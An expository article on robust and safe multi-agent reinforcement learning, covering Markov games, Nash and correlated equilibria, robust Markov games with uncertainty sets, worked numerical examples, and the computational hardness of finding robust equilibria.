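# Robust and safe multi-agent reinforcement learning under model uncertainty and adversarial agents

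## What can go wrong when several agents learn together?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error to make decisions in a shared environment. Researchers hope to use it for drone swarms, robot teams, power grids and traffic signals. The agents usually train in a simulator, but the environment where they are later used may behave differently. One agent may also turn hostile, or somebody may feed an agent false sensor readings. Work on robust MARL aims to maintain performance under these conditions. Work on safe MARL aims to keep the agents within set limits, such as a minimum distance between vehicles, while they pursue their task.

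### From one agent to several

A single learning agent faces a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent chooses an action, and the environment gives a numerical reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks later rewards.

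Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through an example with a corridor of three cells. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The value $v$ of the middle cell then satisfies $v = 0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.9\,v$, so $v$ is about 0.976. The left-hand cell, one step further away, is worth about 0.857. If the real floor is slippery and a step succeeds only half the time, the middle cell is worth about 0.909. The model's estimate was wrong, but the error does not change the best policy, which is still to walk right.

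A Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game, puts several agents into this picture. In the version that Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, use, it consists of a set of states $\mathcal S$, an action set $\mathcal A_i$ for each of $n$ agents, a horizon of $H$ steps, transition probabilities $P_h(s' \mid s, \mathbf a)$ and a reward function $r_{i,h}(s, \mathbf a)$ for each agent. The bold $\mathbf a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is the joint action, meaning all the agents' simultaneous choices together. If the agents follow the joint policy $\pi$, agent $i$ can expect from state $s$

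$$V_i^{\pi,P}(s) = \mathbb E_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_{i,t}(s_t, \mathbf a_t) \,\middle|\, s_1 = s\right].$$

Agent $i$'s return depends on $\pi$, and therefore on what the other agents do. It also depends on $P$, which the designers know only approximately.

The reward functions determine which agents have the same interests. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In a two-agent competitive, or zero-sum, game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. A general-sum game places no restriction on the rewards, so interests may partly overlap. *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "mixed" for tasks in which teammates share one reward while their team plays a zero-sum game against another.

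When several agents learn together, the transition probabilities that agent $i$ experiences change during training because they depend on the other agents' policies. Convergence proofs for single-agent methods assume that these probabilities stay fixed. If the other agents' policies never changed, agent $i$ would face an ordinary Markov decision process. This problem, called non-stationarity, arises even when the simulator is perfect.

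### What counts as a solution

For a single agent, a solution is a policy with the highest value. When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on the others' policies, so researchers use solution concepts from game theory. The game of chicken shows most of the problems with a single state and a single step. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff.

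| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently, if at all, and none can do better by changing its own policy alone. In a Markov game, this means that $V_i^{\pi,P}(s) \ge V_i^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i},P}(s)$ for every agent $i$, state $s$ and alternative policy $\pi_i'$, where $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the policies of all the other agents. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, for a total payoff of 9. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, and the expected total is about 9.33.

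In a correlated equilibrium, agents coordinate through a mediator, which in software can be a shared random seed. The mediator draws a joint action and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent can gain by deviating from its recommendation. Garrido-Merchán lets the mediator choose "both swerve" half the time and each of the two mixed outcomes a quarter of the time. A driver told "straight" knows the other will swerve, so going straight earns 7 and swerving earns 6. A driver told "swerve" knows the other will swerve with probability 2/3, so either action has an expected payoff of 14/3. Both drivers therefore obey, and the expected total payoff rises to 10.5.

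A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a weaker condition than a correlated equilibrium because an agent must decide whether to deviate before it sees its recommendation. Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference, which disappears in games where each agent has only two actions. If the mediator always recommends the same action to both players, choosing each of the three with equal probability, every round is a tie. A player who commits beforehand to always playing rock also averages zero, so the arrangement is a CCE. But a player told to play rock knows that the opponent will also play rock and can win with paper, so the arrangement is not a correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE.

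The coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), the weakest of these notions, gets so much attention because learning leads to it. If each agent in a repeated matrix game does as well on average, in the long run, as the best single action it could have stuck to, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of CCEs. Nash equilibria have no such guarantee outside special classes of games.

Even agents that want the same thing can reach an equilibrium with a poor payoff. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents share a payoff of 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. They get −20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 0 for any other mismatch. All three matches are equilibria. While its partner is still exploring at random, an agent expects −3.33 from the first action, −4.67 from the second and 1.33 from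 the third, so independent learners drift to the third and receive 4 instead of 10. A related failure appears only when agents from different training runs are paired. One run may settle on "always send 0" and another on "always send 1", each with a perfect score, but a pair with one agent from each run scores zero.

### How such agents train

Most cooperative systems use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a critic, which estimates values, may use the global state and every agent's actions. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it computes $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. Each agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ uses only its own observation $o_i$, so the critic can be dropped after training. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), the alternatives are to keep central control throughout, which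 requires fast and reliable communication, or to have no central control even during training.

Experiments often use three algorithms from this family. MADDPG gives each agent a deterministic policy and trains it with a critic that takes in all the agents' observations and actions. MAPPO adapts proximal policy optimisation, a single-agent method that keeps each policy update small, by adding a value function that can use central information. QMIX learns a separate action-value function for each agent and combines them into a team value that never falls when one agent's value rises, so the agents' individual best actions together form the best joint action.

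Hu and colleagues point out that methods with a central training phase typically assume a fixed set of agents and full observability during training, and often struggle when either changes at deployment.

### A small error in the model, a different equilibrium

Shi and colleagues built a two-player game to show how sensitive an equilibrium can be to the model. A fisherman chooses between legal and illegal fishing while an officer chooses whether to patrol. The state, from 0 to 100, counts the fisherman's punishments, and at 100 he loses his licence. Illegal fishing brings a punishment with probability $p$, which moves the count up by one; otherwise the count stays where it is. Legal fishing costs the fisherman 1 per round. Illegal fishing costs him 20 if he is punished and nothing if he is not. The expected payoffs per round, the fisherman's first, are these:

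| | No patrol | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fishing | −1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Illegal fishing | −20p, 1 | −20p, 3 − 2p |

These expected payoffs are the same in every state, including state 100, so the players can treat each round separately. The fisherman expects −1 from fishing legally and $-20p$ from fishing illegally, which are equal at $p = 0.05$. In city A, where $p$ is 0.049, his expected payoff from illegal fishing is −0.98, so he prefers it, and the officer then prefers to patrol, which yields 2.902 instead of 1. In city B, where $p$ is 0.051, illegal fishing yields −1.02, so he fishes legally and the officer stays in. The count stays at zero in city B, but in city A it rises by one roughly every twenty rounds, and the fisherman loses his licence after about two thousand rounds.

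Shi and colleagues use the game to illustrate how a policy from a simulator can cause a catastrophic drop in payoff when the real environment differs slightly, but the drop in this game is milder. If the players carry city A's equilibrium into city B, the fisherman gets 0.02 less per round than by fishing legally, and the officer receives 2.898 instead of 2.902. The reward table has no penalty for losing the licence, and patrols have no effect on the chance of punishment. The players' behaviour jumps at 0.05, and this changes the state in which the game ends up. That change is still serious for anyone who cares about the final state, but it will not show up in the agents' rewards.

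The remedy is to plan for a range of models. If both players assume the worst value of $p$ within 0.005 of their city's figure, illegal fishing is worth −1.08 in city A and −1.12 in city B, and the fisherman fishes legally in both. A robust Markov game generalises this idea to a set of models, with each agent judging a joint policy by its own worst-case return over the set. The outcome is still sensitive to $p$, however. With the same margin, the switch now comes at a nominal $p$ of 0.045, and two cities on either side of that figure would again have different outcomes.

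### What can change, and when

A wrong transition probability is one of several disturbances that agents may face. The table sorts these disturbances by what changes and whether it changes during training or after deployment.

| What changes | During training | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | The simulator has the wrong mass or friction | Wear or weather alters the dynamics |
| Rewards | An attacker falsifies the reward signal | Outcomes pay differently from what the designers assumed |
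| Observations | Faulty sensors feed the learner | A sensor drifts, or somebody spoofs it |
| Messages | Agents learn over an unreliable channel | A message arrives altered |
| An agent's actions | A partner deviates while the others learn | A motor fails, or an attacker takes control |
| Training data | Somebody inserts false experience | The policy keeps what it learned from it |

Disturbed transitions and disturbed observations are easy to confuse because both can lead to the same crash. A false observation doesn't change the physics. The agent receives $\hat s = s + \delta$ instead of the true state $s$, with the size of $\delta$ limited by $\epsilon$, and chooses an action that suits $\hat s$ rather than $s$. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects disturbances of the transitions with robust decision processes and treats disturbances of the observations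 as a separate family. With several agents, false observations can also break coordination without looking odd to any one agent. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), small changes to the observations make agents disagree about which enemy is weakest, so they may fire at different targets. The attacker in that paper may be able to read the true observation before altering it, as when intercepting a transmission, or may have to alter it without seeing it, as in GPS spoofing.

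The table lists messages separately because agents that each see only part of the environment rely on them to coordinate. Corrupting a message does not always do damage. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) explains that the misled agent may choose a different action that leads to much the same outcome.

The effect of a disturbance also depends on how many agents it reaches and whether it is deliberate. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested thirteen kinds of disturbance in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Six altered observations, using random noise, a worst case chosen at each step from the policy's gradients, or an attack learned by reinforcement learning, each applied either weakly to all agents or more strongly to one. Another six did the same to actions, by mixing a disturbing policy $\hat\pi$ into the agent's own policy $\pi$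 as $\epsilon\hat\pi + (1-\epsilon)\pi$. The last varied physical parameters such as mass.

Designers can also disturb the agents on purpose during training to make them more robust. The right strength is hard to set because small errors compound from step to step. Agents learn little if the disturbance is too weak, but one that is too strong makes the task unsolvable and leaves them nothing to learn from.

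### Robustness and safety

Robustness is how well the agents perform under disturbance, but researchers measure it in different ways. Li and colleagues define it as the average return over a distribution of disturbances, whereas the robust Markov game uses the worst case in a set. The average can be high even if one rare disturbance makes the team fail. Li and colleagues distinguish robustness from resilience, which they measure by starting the agents in a state that a disturbance has already disrupted and letting them act without further disturbance.

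Safety concerns limits. The usual model is the constrained Markov game, in which agents collect costs as well as rewards. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the requirement as

$$J_C^i(\pi) = \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C^i(s_t, \mathbf a_t)\right] \le c^i \quad \text{for every agent } i,$$

where $C^i$ is the cost to agent $i$, for instance for coming too close to another robot, and $c^i$ is its limit. The team maximises its expected reward among the policies that satisfy this. Because the limit applies to an expectation, a policy can meet it and still break it badly in some individual runs.

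A team of agents can be robust to an attack, as measured by its task reward, and still become unsafe. Zhu and colleagues fed slightly false observations to a few agents, which raised the team's safety costs while its reward stayed close to normal. An operator who watched only the reward would have had no reason to intervene. A team can also stay safe but fail at its task. For example, vehicles that halt whenever a sensor reading looks doubtful may never exceed a safety limit, but they may also never complete a delivery.

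## How does a robust Markov game represent an uncertain model?

In the fishing game, both players planned for a range of values of a single probability, and both used the same margin. In the general definition of a robust Markov game, every transition probability can vary, and different agents can guard against different errors.

### From robust planning to robust games

The single-agent version came first. A planner who estimates transition probabilities from data gets only an approximate model, called the nominal model. A robust Markov decision process therefore asks for the policy that solves

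$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal P} R(\pi, P),$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under model $P$, and $\mathcal P$ is the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the problem back to 1973, although most of the research dates from the mid-2000s onwards. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credits two papers of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, with showing that dynamic programming still works here. A planner can compute values backwards from later states to earlier ones, provided that the set allows a separate worst case for each state and action.

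Game theorists faced a similar uncertainty about payoffs. Aghassi and Bertsimas (2006) studied one-shot games whose players know only a set of possible payoffs, and had each player prepare for the worst payoffs in the set. Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011) extended this approach to games that move from state to state. They called these robust stochastic games and proved that equilibria exist.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) brought the model into multi-agent learning. The researchers were motivated by autonomous car racing, where policies trained in a simulator often perform poorly on a real track. They treated rewards as uncertain too, because a self-driving car in traffic does not know exactly what the other cars are trying to achieve. Their robust Markov game protects an agent against errors in the model, but not against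 other agents that depart from their policies. They regard robustness to such departures as a different kind of robustness.

### Each agent against its own nature

Shi and colleagues define the game for a finite horizon. They start from a nominal model $P^0$ and give agent $i$ a radius $\sigma_i$ and a measure of distance $\rho$ between probability distributions. At step $h$, in state $s$ and after joint action $\mathbf a$, the agent considers every next-state distribution in the ball

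$$\mathcal U_i(h,s,\mathbf a) = \left\{\, p : \rho\big(p,\, P^0_h(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf a)\big) \le \sigma_i \right\}.$$

The agent's full uncertainty set $\mathcal U_i$ contains every model that takes one distribution from each of these balls, in any combination. The robust value of a joint policy $\pi$ to agent $i$ is its lowest value over the set:

$$V_i^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s) = \min_{P \in \mathcal U_i} V_i^{\pi,P}(s).$$

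Agents may use different radii and even different distance measures. Zhang and colleagues instead give each agent its own set of possible rewards but have all agents share one set of possible transitions.

The minimisation can be seen as the move of an imaginary player, called nature, who chooses the model that minimises the agent's return. Each agent has its own nature, so a game with $n$ agents becomes one with $2n$ players. These natures can choose different models. For example, one driver may plan for an icy road while another, on the same road at the same moment, plans for a dry one on which its rivals are faster. A robust value is therefore a lower bound on one agent's return, and there may be no single model under which several agents all receive their robust values.

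Because nature can choose separately for each step, state and joint action, the robust value satisfies a recursion, the robust Bellman equation:

$$V_{i,h}^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s) = \mathbb E_{\mathbf a \sim \pi_h(s)}\left[ r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a) + \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal U_i(h,s,\mathbf a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_{i,h+1}^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s') \right].$$

The value after the last step is zero, so anyone who knows the nominal model can start there and work backwards. The only difference from the ordinary Bellman equation is the minimum, known as the robust backup. Because the minimum is inside the expectation, nature chooses after seeing which joint action the agents drew. Games without a final step use the same equation with a discount factor $\gamma$. For the single-agent case, Grand-Clément shows that each application of this discounted equation shrinks the gap between any two candidate value functions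 to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Repeated application therefore converges to a unique solution from any starting guess.

### Computing the worst case

Suppose a joint action leads to three states with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these states are worth 10, 6 and 0 to the agent from then on. The ordinary backup is $0.5 \cdot 10 + 0.3 \cdot 6 + 0.2 \cdot 0 = 6.8$. With a total variation (TV) radius of 0.1, nature can move up to 0.1 of the probability between states. The worst case moves 0.1 from the best state to the worst, which makes the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and lowers the value to 5.8. With a radius of 0.6, nature would move all 0.5 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one to the worst, which lowers the value to 1.2.

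A general formula replaces this search over distributions with a search over one number. Write $p$ for the nominal probabilities and $u$ for the values of the next states. The dual formula, which Shi and colleagues use in their algorithm, is

$$\min_{\mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\sigma} \sum_{s'} q(s')u(s') = \max_{\alpha}\left\{ \sum_{s'} p(s')\min\big(u(s'),\alpha\big) - \sigma\big(\alpha - \min_{s'} u(s')\big)\right\},$$

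where $\alpha$ ranges from the lowest value in $u$ to the highest.

The number $\alpha$ caps the values, which can only lower their average. Once the values lie between $\min u$ and $\alpha$, moving a probability of $\sigma$ can lower the average further by at most $\sigma(\alpha - \min u)$. Every cap therefore gives a lower bound on the agent's worst-case average, and the best cap gives that average exactly. In the example, the best cap is 10 for radius 0.1, which gives $6.8 - 0.1 \cdot 10 = 5.8$, and 6 for radius 0.6, which gives $4.8 - 0.6 \cdot 6 = 1.2$. The best cap is the value of the last state from which nature takes probability before reaching the limit $\sigma$.

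### Which models belong in the set

TV distance is one of several choices. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\sum q \ln(q/p)$ and the chi-square divergence $\sum (q-p)^2/p$ both measure change relative to the nominal probability, so the same increase counts for more when the nominal probability is small. With a contamination set, nature replaces a fraction $\theta$ of the nominal distribution with any distribution, and the backup becomes $(1-\theta)\sum p\,u + \theta \min u$. Here is how each choice affects the example above when the radius, or $\theta$, is 0.1.

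| Uncertainty set | Worst-case probabilities | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None (nominal model) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 6.80 |
| Contamination | 0.45, 0.27, 0.28 | 6.12 |
| TV | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 5.80 |
| Chi-square | 0.37, 0.32, 0.31 | 5.59 |
| KL | 0.32, 0.30, 0.38 | 5.01 |

The same radius allows very different worst-case losses under different distances, so a radius chosen for one distance does not carry over to another. With the chi-square distance, the worst-case mean of the next state's value is the nominal mean minus $\sqrt{\sigma}$ times the standard deviation, unless the radius $\sigma$ is large enough to push some probability to zero. This set therefore penalizes an agent for variable outcomes.

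The sets differ more when the nominal model gives an outcome zero probability. If we add a fourth state, a crash worth −20 that has probability zero in the simulator, the TV value falls from 5.8 to 3.8, because nature now moves its tenth of the probability from the best state to the crash. The contamination value falls from 6.12 to 4.12. The KL and chi-square values don't change, because both divergences are infinite for any distribution that gives the crash a positive probability. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) needs an extra condition to keep TV sets within the outcomes that the nominal model allows, while chi-square and KL sets stay there automatically.

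A KL or chi-square set of any radius therefore gives no protection against accidents that never occurred in simulation. If the designer is sure that the simulator's impossible events really are impossible, an unrestricted TV set adds unnecessary caution. In his review of single-agent results, Wang also reports that TV sets never make a problem harder to learn than its ordinary version, whereas chi-square sets can make it considerably harder.

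Uncertain rewards are simpler to handle. If each reward may be off by at most $c$, independently for every state and joint action, nature subtracts $c$ from every reward.

### What nature may choose separately

Rectangularity determines which of nature's choices are independent. In the definition of Shi and colleagues, nature chooses separately for each pair of state and joint action, which makes the set state-action rectangular. Zhang and colleagues use the weaker, state-wise form, in which nature makes one choice per state, covering all the actions, so making one action worse may mean making another better.

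This difference determines whether randomising helps against nature. Grand-Clément gives an example in which a single agent tries to leave a state. On one reading of his formulas, the first action succeeds with probability $p$ and gives a reward of 1 on success, the second succeeds with probability $1-p$ and gives a reward of 2, and failure leaves the agent where it was. The discount factor is 0.5, and $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent always takes the same action, nature can make that action fail every time, by setting $p = 0$ for the first or $p = 1$ for the second, and the agent never gets out. But if the agent takes the first action with probability $\sqrt 3 - 1$, about 0.73, its value is at least 0.845 whatever $p$ is, and no other policy guarantees as much.

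If nature can set the two success probabilities separately, it makes both zero, and every policy has a value of zero. With a state-action rectangular set, nature effectively moves after the agent has drawn its action, so randomising gives the agent only an average of the worst cases of its individual actions. That average can't exceed the best of those worst cases, so a single agent always has an optimal policy without randomisation. Agents in a game may still have to randomise against each other, as in rock-paper-scissors.

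The escape problem also shows that requiring the stronger form of rectangularity enlarges the uncertainty set. Replacing a state-wise set with the smallest state-action rectangular set that contains it admits combinations of errors that the original set excluded, so robust values can fall but not rise. There are other ways to define the set. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026), for example, uses sets that depend on the agents' policies, which affects how much data learning requires.

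### Robust equilibria

The solution concepts carry over once robust values replace ordinary ones. A joint policy $\pi$ in which the agents randomise independently is a robust Nash equilibrium if

$$V_i^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s) \ge V_i^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i},\,\sigma_i}(s) \quad \text{for every agent } i,\ \text{state } s \text{ and alternative policy } \pi_i'.$$

Each side of the inequality has its own minimum over models, so the worst-case model may change when an agent deviates. If a mediator can correlate the agents' actions, the same inequality defines a robust coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

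In a robust correlated equilibrium, an agent also cannot gain by deviating in a way that depends on its recommended action. Let $f_i$ be any rule that assigns agent $i$ a substitute for each recommended action, in each state and at each step, and write $f_i \diamond \pi$ for the resulting joint policy. The equilibrium requires $V_i^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s) \ge V_i^{f_i \diamond \pi,\,\sigma_i}(s)$ for every such rule. Algorithms usually aim for an $\varepsilon$-approximate version of one of the three equilibria, in which no deviation raises an agent's robust value by more than $\varepsilon$.

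With such an equilibrium, an agent's expected return is at least its robust value if the real model lies in the agent's uncertainty set and the other agents keep to $\pi$. However, the joint policy may not be an equilibrium of the real game. In city A of the fishing game, for example, the cautious fisherman stays within the law, although he would do slightly better by fishing illegally.

For a finite horizon and state-action rectangular uncertainty sets, the existence of a robust Nash equilibrium follows from Nash's theorem for one-shot games. At the last step, each state is a matrix game whose payoffs are the rewards, so it has a Nash equilibrium, possibly with randomised actions. The equilibrium payoffs become the values of those states. One step earlier, the payoff of each joint action is its reward plus the robust backup of these values, which again gives a matrix game with an equilibrium.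 Repeating this back to the first step gives each agent a policy. No agent can gain by changing its action at any single step, so by induction none can gain by changing its whole policy. Every Nash equilibrium of a matrix game is also a correlated and a coarse correlated equilibrium, so robust versions of all three exist. Shi and colleagues credit Blanchet and colleagues (2023) with the existence result for general divergences.

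Discounted games have no last step from which to work backward. Zhang and colleagues proved that an equilibrium with time-independent policies exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the uncertainty sets are compact, meaning closed and bounded. Proofs of such results usually use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent $i$ faces a single-agent robust problem. At each state, its payoff is a minimum of linear functions of its own action probabilities. Such a minimum is concave, so any mixture of two best choices is also a best choice. The map from joint policies to best responses then meets the theorem's conditions, so it has a fixed point, which is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response to the others.

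Grand-Clément uses the same theorem for one agent and nature, and points out that the policies optimal from one starting state may not form a convex set, because an agent can behave arbitrarily in states it never visits. The proof therefore has to use policies that are optimal from every starting state.

Neither proof shows that the equilibrium is unique. When all radii are zero, the robust game is an ordinary game, and chicken still has its three Nash equilibria. The existence of an equilibrium also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find one in reasonable time.

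### How a zero-sum game stops being zero-sum

Shi and colleagues observe that a two-player zero-sum game is generally no longer zero-sum when the players become robust, because they may select different worst-case models. If the states in the three-state example are worth 10, 6 and 0 to the first player and −10, −6 and 0 to the opponent, the joint action is worth 6.8 to the first player and −6.8 to the opponent under the nominal model. Now suppose both players use the same TV uncertainty set with radius 0.1. The first player's worst-case model shifts probability towards the last state, which lowers that player's value to 5.8. The opponent's worst-case model shifts probability the other way, to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which lowers the opponent's value to −7.8. The two robust values add up to −2 rather than 0.

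Suppose another joint action guarantees a payment of exactly 6.5 from the opponent to the first player. The first player prefers 6.5 to 5.8, and the opponent would rather lose 6.5 than 7.8. In a true zero-sum game, no outcome can be better than another for both players. Here both benefit from avoiding uncertainty, so the fast algorithms that rely on strictly opposed interests no longer apply.

A cooperative game can similarly become general-sum when each agent has its own radius, which Shi and colleagues present as a way to accommodate individual preferences. Two teammates with the same rewards and the same uncertainty set share a worst case, so they still agree on everything. But if one uses a radius of 0.1 and the other 0.3, the first values the uncertain joint action at 5.8 and the second values it at 3.8. The first would therefore choose the uncertain action over a guaranteed 5, while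 the second would take the 5, even though they have the same rewards.

### Is planning for the worst too cautious?

A common complaint is that robust agents prepare for worlds that could never exist. This can happen with rectangular uncertainty sets because they ignore links between model errors in different states. For example, if a robot's wheels grip less than the simulator assumed, they grip less everywhere, but a rectangular set lets nature choose the grip separately for each state.

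A calculation with one of Grand-Clément's examples shows how rectangularity can lower the return an agent can guarantee. An agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and acts once. A single unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 governs both states. In the first, the agent's better action is worth $1-p$. In the second, the agent can take a certain 0 or a gamble worth $2p-1$. A rectangular model lets nature choose $p$ separately in each state. Nature then makes the first action worth 0 and the gamble worth −1, so the agent refuses the gamble and can guarantee only 0. If both states must share the same $p$, the agent should take the gamble with probability one half. Its expected return is then $\tfrac12\left[(1-p) + \tfrac12(2p-1)\right] = 0.25$, whatever $p$ is.

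Caution also compounds over time, so a radius that looks modest for one transition can make an agent treat a long task as hopeless. Even if a task never fails under the nominal model, a TV radius of 0.1 allows nature to move a tenth of the probability to a terminal failure at every step. The chance of surviving ten steps is then 35%, and the chance of surviving fifty is about 0.5%.

Rectangular sets are defended mostly on the grounds that the alternatives are harder to compute with. Grand-Clément proves that, for a compact set, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set's convex hull (the set together with all mixtures of its members) is state-wise rectangular. For general convex sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method and few expect one.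 His proof encodes the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. This is a good reason to use rectangular sets, but it does not justify the extra caution they cause. Where a state-wise set is practical, it recovers some of the loss from that caution, as the escape problem showed.

Data can sometimes supply the radius, which addresses a second complaint, that it is an arbitrary number that decides the result. A planner can define the uncertainty set as a confidence region around the estimated model, with narrower margins for transitions it has observed more often. As Grand-Clément explains, if the region contains the true model with 95% probability, the policy's true return is no lower than its computed worst case with at least that probability. In a game, this guarantee holds for each agent only as long as the others follow the joint policy.

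Such regions widen quickly, though. By Hoeffding's inequality, a hundred observations of a transition with two outcomes estimate its probability to within about 0.14 at 95% confidence. Covering a thousand such transitions at once widens each margin to about 0.23. The method also measures only sampling error. A million runs of a simulator will estimate the simulator's probabilities almost exactly, but they cannot show how far the simulator is from the real environment. That gap motivated the whole approach, and the radius needed to cover it remains a judgement unless somebody collects data from the real system.

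Real friction or mass stays much the same over time, but letting nature change the model at each step does not make the worst case any worse when the agents' policies depend only on the current state. Once those policies are fixed, nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and in a discounted process it can do just as well with a choice that does not change over time. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) includes the corresponding result for a game with $N$ players and state-action rectangular sets, where a fixed model attains the worst case over all changing ones. The extra caution comes from letting nature choose the model separately for each state and action.

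The robust Bellman equation can undervalue agents that remember and adapt. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It then returns to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, tossing a coin on every visit has a value of 2.37. An agent that tosses once, sees where it ends up and then sticks to the right action gets 4.29. The robust Bellman equation gives 2.37 because it lets nature swap the two actions on each visit. That figure is correct if the uncertainty set also contains a model in which each action leads to the reward half the time, because the agent has nothing to learn in that model. If the real environment is one of the two original models, the equation undervalues the agent by almost half.

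## Can a robust equilibrium be computed?

The proof that a finite-horizon game has a robust Nash equilibrium also gives a method for computing one, called backward induction. The method requires the nominal model and the uncertainty sets, either known or estimated with a simulator. It solves a one-shot game for every state at every step, working from the last step back to the first. A game with 100 states and 20 steps therefore requires solving 2,000 one-shot games.

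Filling in the payoffs takes little computation. With total variation (TV) sets, a backup takes little longer than sorting the next states by value. Solving the one-shot games is harder because they are general-sum, even if the original game was zero-sum.

### Easy and hard equilibria

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of a one-shot game is easy to find. Let $x(\mathbf a)$ be the probability that the mediator draws joint action $\mathbf a$, and let $Q_i(\mathbf a)$ be agent $i$'s reward plus its robust backup. The probabilities must add up to one, and no agent may gain by committing to a single action $a_i'$ beforehand:

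$$\sum_{\mathbf a} x(\mathbf a)\left[Q_i(\mathbf a) - Q_i(a_i', \mathbf a_{-i})\right] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and action } a_i'.$$

All these conditions are linear in $x$, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. In the game of chicken, maximising the total payoff under these conditions gives the mediator described earlier, with a total of 10.5. The table can still be enormous. Two agents with ten actions each have 100 joint actions, and ten such agents have ten billion.

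The linear program also requires state-action rectangularity. With state-wise uncertainty sets, the worst-case model depends on the whole mix of actions, so the conditions are no longer linear.

In a Nash equilibrium, the agents must randomise independently, so $x(\mathbf a)$ has to be a product of the agents' individual probabilities, which makes the problem nonlinear. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for the complexity class PPAD, and Chen, Deng and Teng (2009) proved that this holds even for two players.

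A PPAD problem always has a solution, but finding one may take a very long time. The standard example is a huge network of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where some path starts or ends. One must exist, since the path cannot go on forever or loop back on itself, but following it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

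Linear programming can efficiently find a Nash equilibrium in ordinary two-player zero-sum games. But McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, proved that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard for two-player games with zero-sum nominal payoffs. This holds even when the game has one state and one step, only the rewards are uncertain, and the uncertainty set is state-action rectangular.

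The proof encodes an arbitrary general-sum game as a robust zero-sum game. In Chicken, for example, subtracting 6 from every payoff leaves the drivers' incentives unchanged. In the robust game, the row driver's nominal payoff is then half the row driver's reduced payoff minus half the column driver's, and the margin of error is minus half the sum of the two reduced payoffs. The column driver's nominal payoff is the negative of the row driver's.

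| Joint action | Nominal payoff to row | Margin of error | Row's worst case | Column's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row swerves, column goes straight | −2.5 | 1.5 | −4 | 1 |
| Row goes straight, column swerves | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −4 |
| Both go straight | 0 | 6 | −6 | −6 |

The nominal game has a single equilibrium, in which both drivers go straight. The worst-case payoffs are chicken's payoffs minus 6, so the robust game has the same three equilibria as chicken. The same construction works for any two-player game after subtracting a large enough constant from its payoffs, so a fast method for robust zero-sum games would solve every two-player game. McMahan and colleagues also proved hardness for games with two states and two steps in which the transitions are uncertain and the rewards are known.

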